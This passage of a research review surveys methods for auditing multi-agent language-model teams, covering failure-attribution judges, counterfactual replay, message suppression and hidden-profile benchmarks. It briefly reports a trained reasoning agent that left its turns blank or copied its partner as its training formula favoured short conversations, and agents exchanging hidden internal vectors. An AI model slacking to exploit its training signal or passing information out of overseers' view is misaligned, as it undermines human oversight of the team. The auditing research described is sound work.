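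Newer judges do much better. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 named the right agent in 82% of runs by a hand-crafted team. It named the right step in 36%, even though these runs average 29 steps. The percentages imply a test set of only 28 runs, so small differences between judges are weak evidence that one is better.

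Zheng and colleagues also found that the judges' internal states contain more information about the failing step than their answers do. They trained linear probes to pick out the failing step from the internal states of small open models. On the shorter runs, a probe of Qwen 7B was right 48% of the time, compared with 14% for the best prompt. But only the probes were trained on labelled examples, so part of their advantage could come from learning where the experts tend to place errors.

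A judge's verdict is an explanation that needs testing. Agreement with the experts is a weak test, because the experts worked from the same transcripts. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, point out that a label based on a finished transcript can't show whether something caused the failure or merely accompanied it. Labels can also reward shortcuts. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, cite a finding that always naming the last step is correct 67% to 96% of the time on existing test suites.

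Canale and Soulis test a diagnosis by acting on it. The judge names a step $t$ and proposes a replacement action $a'$. The software restores the state just before that step, carries out the new action and lets the original agent continue. It does this five times, then does the same with the agent's own action $a_t$ as a placebo, since some runs succeed on a second try anyway. If $Y$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the score is

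$$\frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} Y_j(t, a') - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} Y_j(t, a_t)$$

On 62 failures, the best of 13 judges scored 51.3 percentage points, though no difference between judges was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. When Canale and Soulis forced a strong judge to intervene at the last step, its score fell by 17.1 points, so that shortcut doesn't work here. These failures came from agents working alone, but the same procedure could be applied to a team.

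An auditor who replays runs should first check that an unedited replay matches the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of an environment in which tools sometimes fail at random. Restored copies of the same state always matched one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states did not include the position in the sequence of random numbers. Restoring that position as well removed every mismatch.

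Even a successful repair doesn't show what information the agent was using. The same replacement action would fix a wrong refund whether the agent never opened the policy document, misread it, or copied an earlier refund.

### Scoring agents and suppressing messages

Removal scores apply directly to language models. *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (2026) reports Shapley values for a team whose models propose strategies and vote on each other's proposals. Without shared memory, the largest model had the highest value at every level of difficulty, even at levels where the team more often chose a smaller model to do the work. This is probably because the largest model's votes helped the team choose well.

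The checks' weaknesses also carry over to teams of language models. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) considers a team in which every agent has an identical clone, so each agent's removal score (known in this area as a leave-one-out score) is zero. Deleting an agent can also break a pipeline that requires a message at that point, which inflates the score of an agent whose message was useless.

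Suppressing a message avoids the second problem because the agent stays in place. In *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied pairs of agents in which one plans and the other carries out the reasoning. They blocked all attention to the words of one step and measured how much the model's predictions for the next step changed. A small change suggests that the blocked step had little effect on the next one.

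Under a training method called ReMA, the reasoning agent's influence rose slightly at first and then fell towards zero, while the planner's grew. The reasoning agent often left its turn blank or copied the planner. Zhang and colleagues trace this partly to a training formula that divides by the number of turns, which favours short conversations. They removed that division, rewarded influential steps and let the reasoning agent discard its earlier work. With these changes, a 7-billion-parameter team's average score over seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 52.0% to 58.4%, compared with 55.1% for a single agent trained in the usual way.

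For training, they use a related score for a message $m$:

$$\Delta\ell = \log P(\text{next step} \mid \text{history without } m) - \log P(\text{next step} \mid \text{history})$$

As printed, the formula gives a negative value when the message made the next step more likely, although the method is meant to reward influence. Anyone reusing the formula should check the sign in the code.

Suppression tests whether the next step depends on a message, so it comes closer to measuring reliance than a removal score does. But it hides every fact, recommendation and turn of phrase in the message at once. It can also miss useful work. If the planner has already written out a calculation, hiding the reasoning agent's correct copy may change nothing.

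### Hidden-profile tests

In 1985, the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus devised a test called a *hidden profile* for human groups. Every member knows some shared facts, which favour a wrong option. Each member also knows private facts, and the right option becomes clear only when the group pools them.

*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) introduces HiddenBench, a set of 65 such tasks for language models. In one, four agents choose where to evacuate people. They all know that West City lies across a bridge and that its hotels have supplies. Only one agent knows that the river is just below the bridge, and a different agent is the only one who knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. Together, these two facts rule out West City.

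Such tests address the auditor's question more directly than any credit or blame label, because the designer knows which fact the team needs and which agent holds it, and can remove or alter that fact. Giving all the facts to one agent also shows whether the model could have solved the task.

Across 15 models, single agents with all the facts were right 80.7% of the time, and teams with the facts split among them 30.1%. To find out where the information was lost, Li and colleagues changed how the agents communicated on 18 of the tasks:

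| Communication | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Free discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| Each agent must share one or two facts and an objection, then weigh the evidence | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Each agent must state everything it knows in the first round | 92.6% | 98.2% |

The agents could use the facts once they were on the table, so the main failure was in sharing them.

These models are old, but the problem persists in more recent tests. In *TeamGym*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) took facts from legal, financial, medical and software documents and checked that each fact was necessary for the right decision and that together they were sufficient. Across eight models, the average success rate fell by 22.9 percentage points when the facts were split across a team, and by another 19.9 when the agents had to find them in the source documents.

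Hidden-profile tests can contain a spurious cue. In *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong*, Imel, Charradi and colleagues (2026) found that a model was right 91% of the time when its notes contained only HiddenBench's private facts, but 6% of the time when they contained only the shared facts. A team could therefore do well by favouring facts that only one agent mentions, without considering what they mean.

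Imel and colleagues built a new benchmark, CrossProfile, in which helpful and misleading facts can each be either private or shared. On HiddenBench, Qwen2.5-7B had reached 88% accuracy with notes that kept the rarest facts first and 42% with notes that kept a random selection. On CrossProfile, the two kinds of notes gave nearly the same accuracy, 64% and 65%.

The same cue makes another HiddenBench result hard to interpret. On three tasks, telling one of four GPT-4.1 agents to dissent raised accuracy from 23% to 49%. Dissent may have drawn out private facts, but the shared facts favour a wrong option in every task, so opposing the early consensus is likely to help even an agent with no information about the task. Dissent is also unreliable, since one dissenter cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy from 89% to 31%.

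### One private fact and two teams

In an invented example, three agents must send a delivery to door A or door B. All of them know that door A is nearer. Only agent 3's prompt contains an inspection report that door A has jammed. Agents 2 and 3 each send a message, and agent 1 then chooses a door.

In the *reader team*, agent 3 passes on the report's contents and agent 1 acts on them. In the *contrarian team*, agent 3 ignores the report and always argues for the farther door, and agent 1 follows its advice. Without a message from agent 3, agent 1 picks the nearer door.

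| Change | Reader team chooses | Contrarian team chooses |
|---|---|---|
| None | B | B |
| Remove agent 3 | A | A |
| Keep agent 3 but delete the report | A | B |
| Rewrite the report to state that door A works | A | B |

If the right door earns 1 point and the wrong one 0, agent 3's leave-one-out score is 1 − 0 = 1 in both teams. This score is correct, since neither team succeeds without agent 3, but only changing the report shows which team uses the fact.

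Redundancy complicates both measures here too. If agent 2 of the reader team also has the report and passes it on, agent 3's leave-one-out score drops to 0, and the auditor has to rewrite both copies to change the choice.

Real language models' answers vary from run to run, so the auditor should run each version several times and compare how often the team picks door B. If the reader team picks it in 19 of 20 runs with the original report and 2 of 20 with the rewritten one, the effect is 0.95 − 0.10 = 0.85. A contrarian team that picks it in 19 of 20 runs with either report has an effect of zero.

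*Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026) uses this design on a larger scale, with agents that exchange internal vectors instead of text. Each of its 1,000 pairs of cases keeps the receiver's information fixed and changes one fact on the sender's side, which changes the right answer.

The auditor has to ask a question whose answer depends on the fact. In *Right Answers, Wrong States*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave one agent in each team misleading evidence and added false statements to the shared information. The teams answered 64.7% of the questions correctly, but they identified the misleading agent only 14.3% of the time and scored 43.1% on reconstructing the true facts. Many of the questions apparently didn't depend on the false statements, so a right answer didn't show that the team had sorted good information from bad.

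### What moved the recipient

Suppose agent 3 writes, "Door A has jammed, so I recommend door B," and agent 1 chooses door B. Agent 1 may have used the information about the jam or simply followed the recommendation, so reading the message doesn't show why it chose that door. To help separate the two explanations, the auditor can keep the rest of the conversation fixed and have agent 1 choose again, once with only the recommendation in the message and once with only the reason.

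Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Accuracy*, ran a similar comparison. Agents first answered questions alone. The researchers froze those answers and let each agent revise its own after seeing nothing new, another agent's bare answer, or that agent's full reasoning. These are the results for Qwen3-4B on medical questions where one agent was right and the other wrong:

| What the recipient saw | Wrong recipients who became right | Right recipients who stayed right |
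|---|---|---|
| No message | 6.9% | 98.3% |
| The other agent's answer | 38.8% | 80.2% |
| Its answer and reasoning | 80.2% | 42.2% |

Many recipients changed their answers after seeing only a bare answer. Full reasoning led more of them to change, some to correct answers and others to incorrect ones. These gains and losses nearly cancelled out, so estimated accuracy over all the questions was 70.3% with no message and 70.9% with full reasoning. An auditor who looked only at overall accuracy would conclude that the messages had little effect.

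Recipients also respond to which agents are said to hold a fact. In CrossProfile, each fact in the notes carries tags naming the agents that hold it. When the helpful facts were private and the misleading ones were shared, removing or shuffling the tags raised accuracy by 13 to 24 points, even though the facts stayed the same.

Messages without useful facts can lower a team's success rate. In TeamGym's tax problems, Park and colleagues gave some agents source documents but none of the necessary facts. They then kept all the messages fixed and had the model make the final decision again. It succeeded 21.2% of the time with every message included and 68.9% of the time without the messages from those agents. The test doesn't show whether the content or the length of these messages caused the lower success rate.

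When a team gets the answer wrong, the auditor also needs to find out where the fact was lost. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) describes two agents checking an order. One knows which of two connectors the customer ordered, and the other knows which one arrived. If each reports only its estimate of the chance that the ordered and delivered connectors match, both correctly report 50%, and the team learns nothing. The agents have to exchange the connector types.

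In another of their tests, the recipient got a complete table of 1,024 entries, which was everything it needed, but answered only 22 of 25 questions correctly. With the same messages and a higher limit on its reasoning, it answered all 25 correctly. Finding the decisive fact in a transcript therefore doesn't show that the recipient managed to use it.
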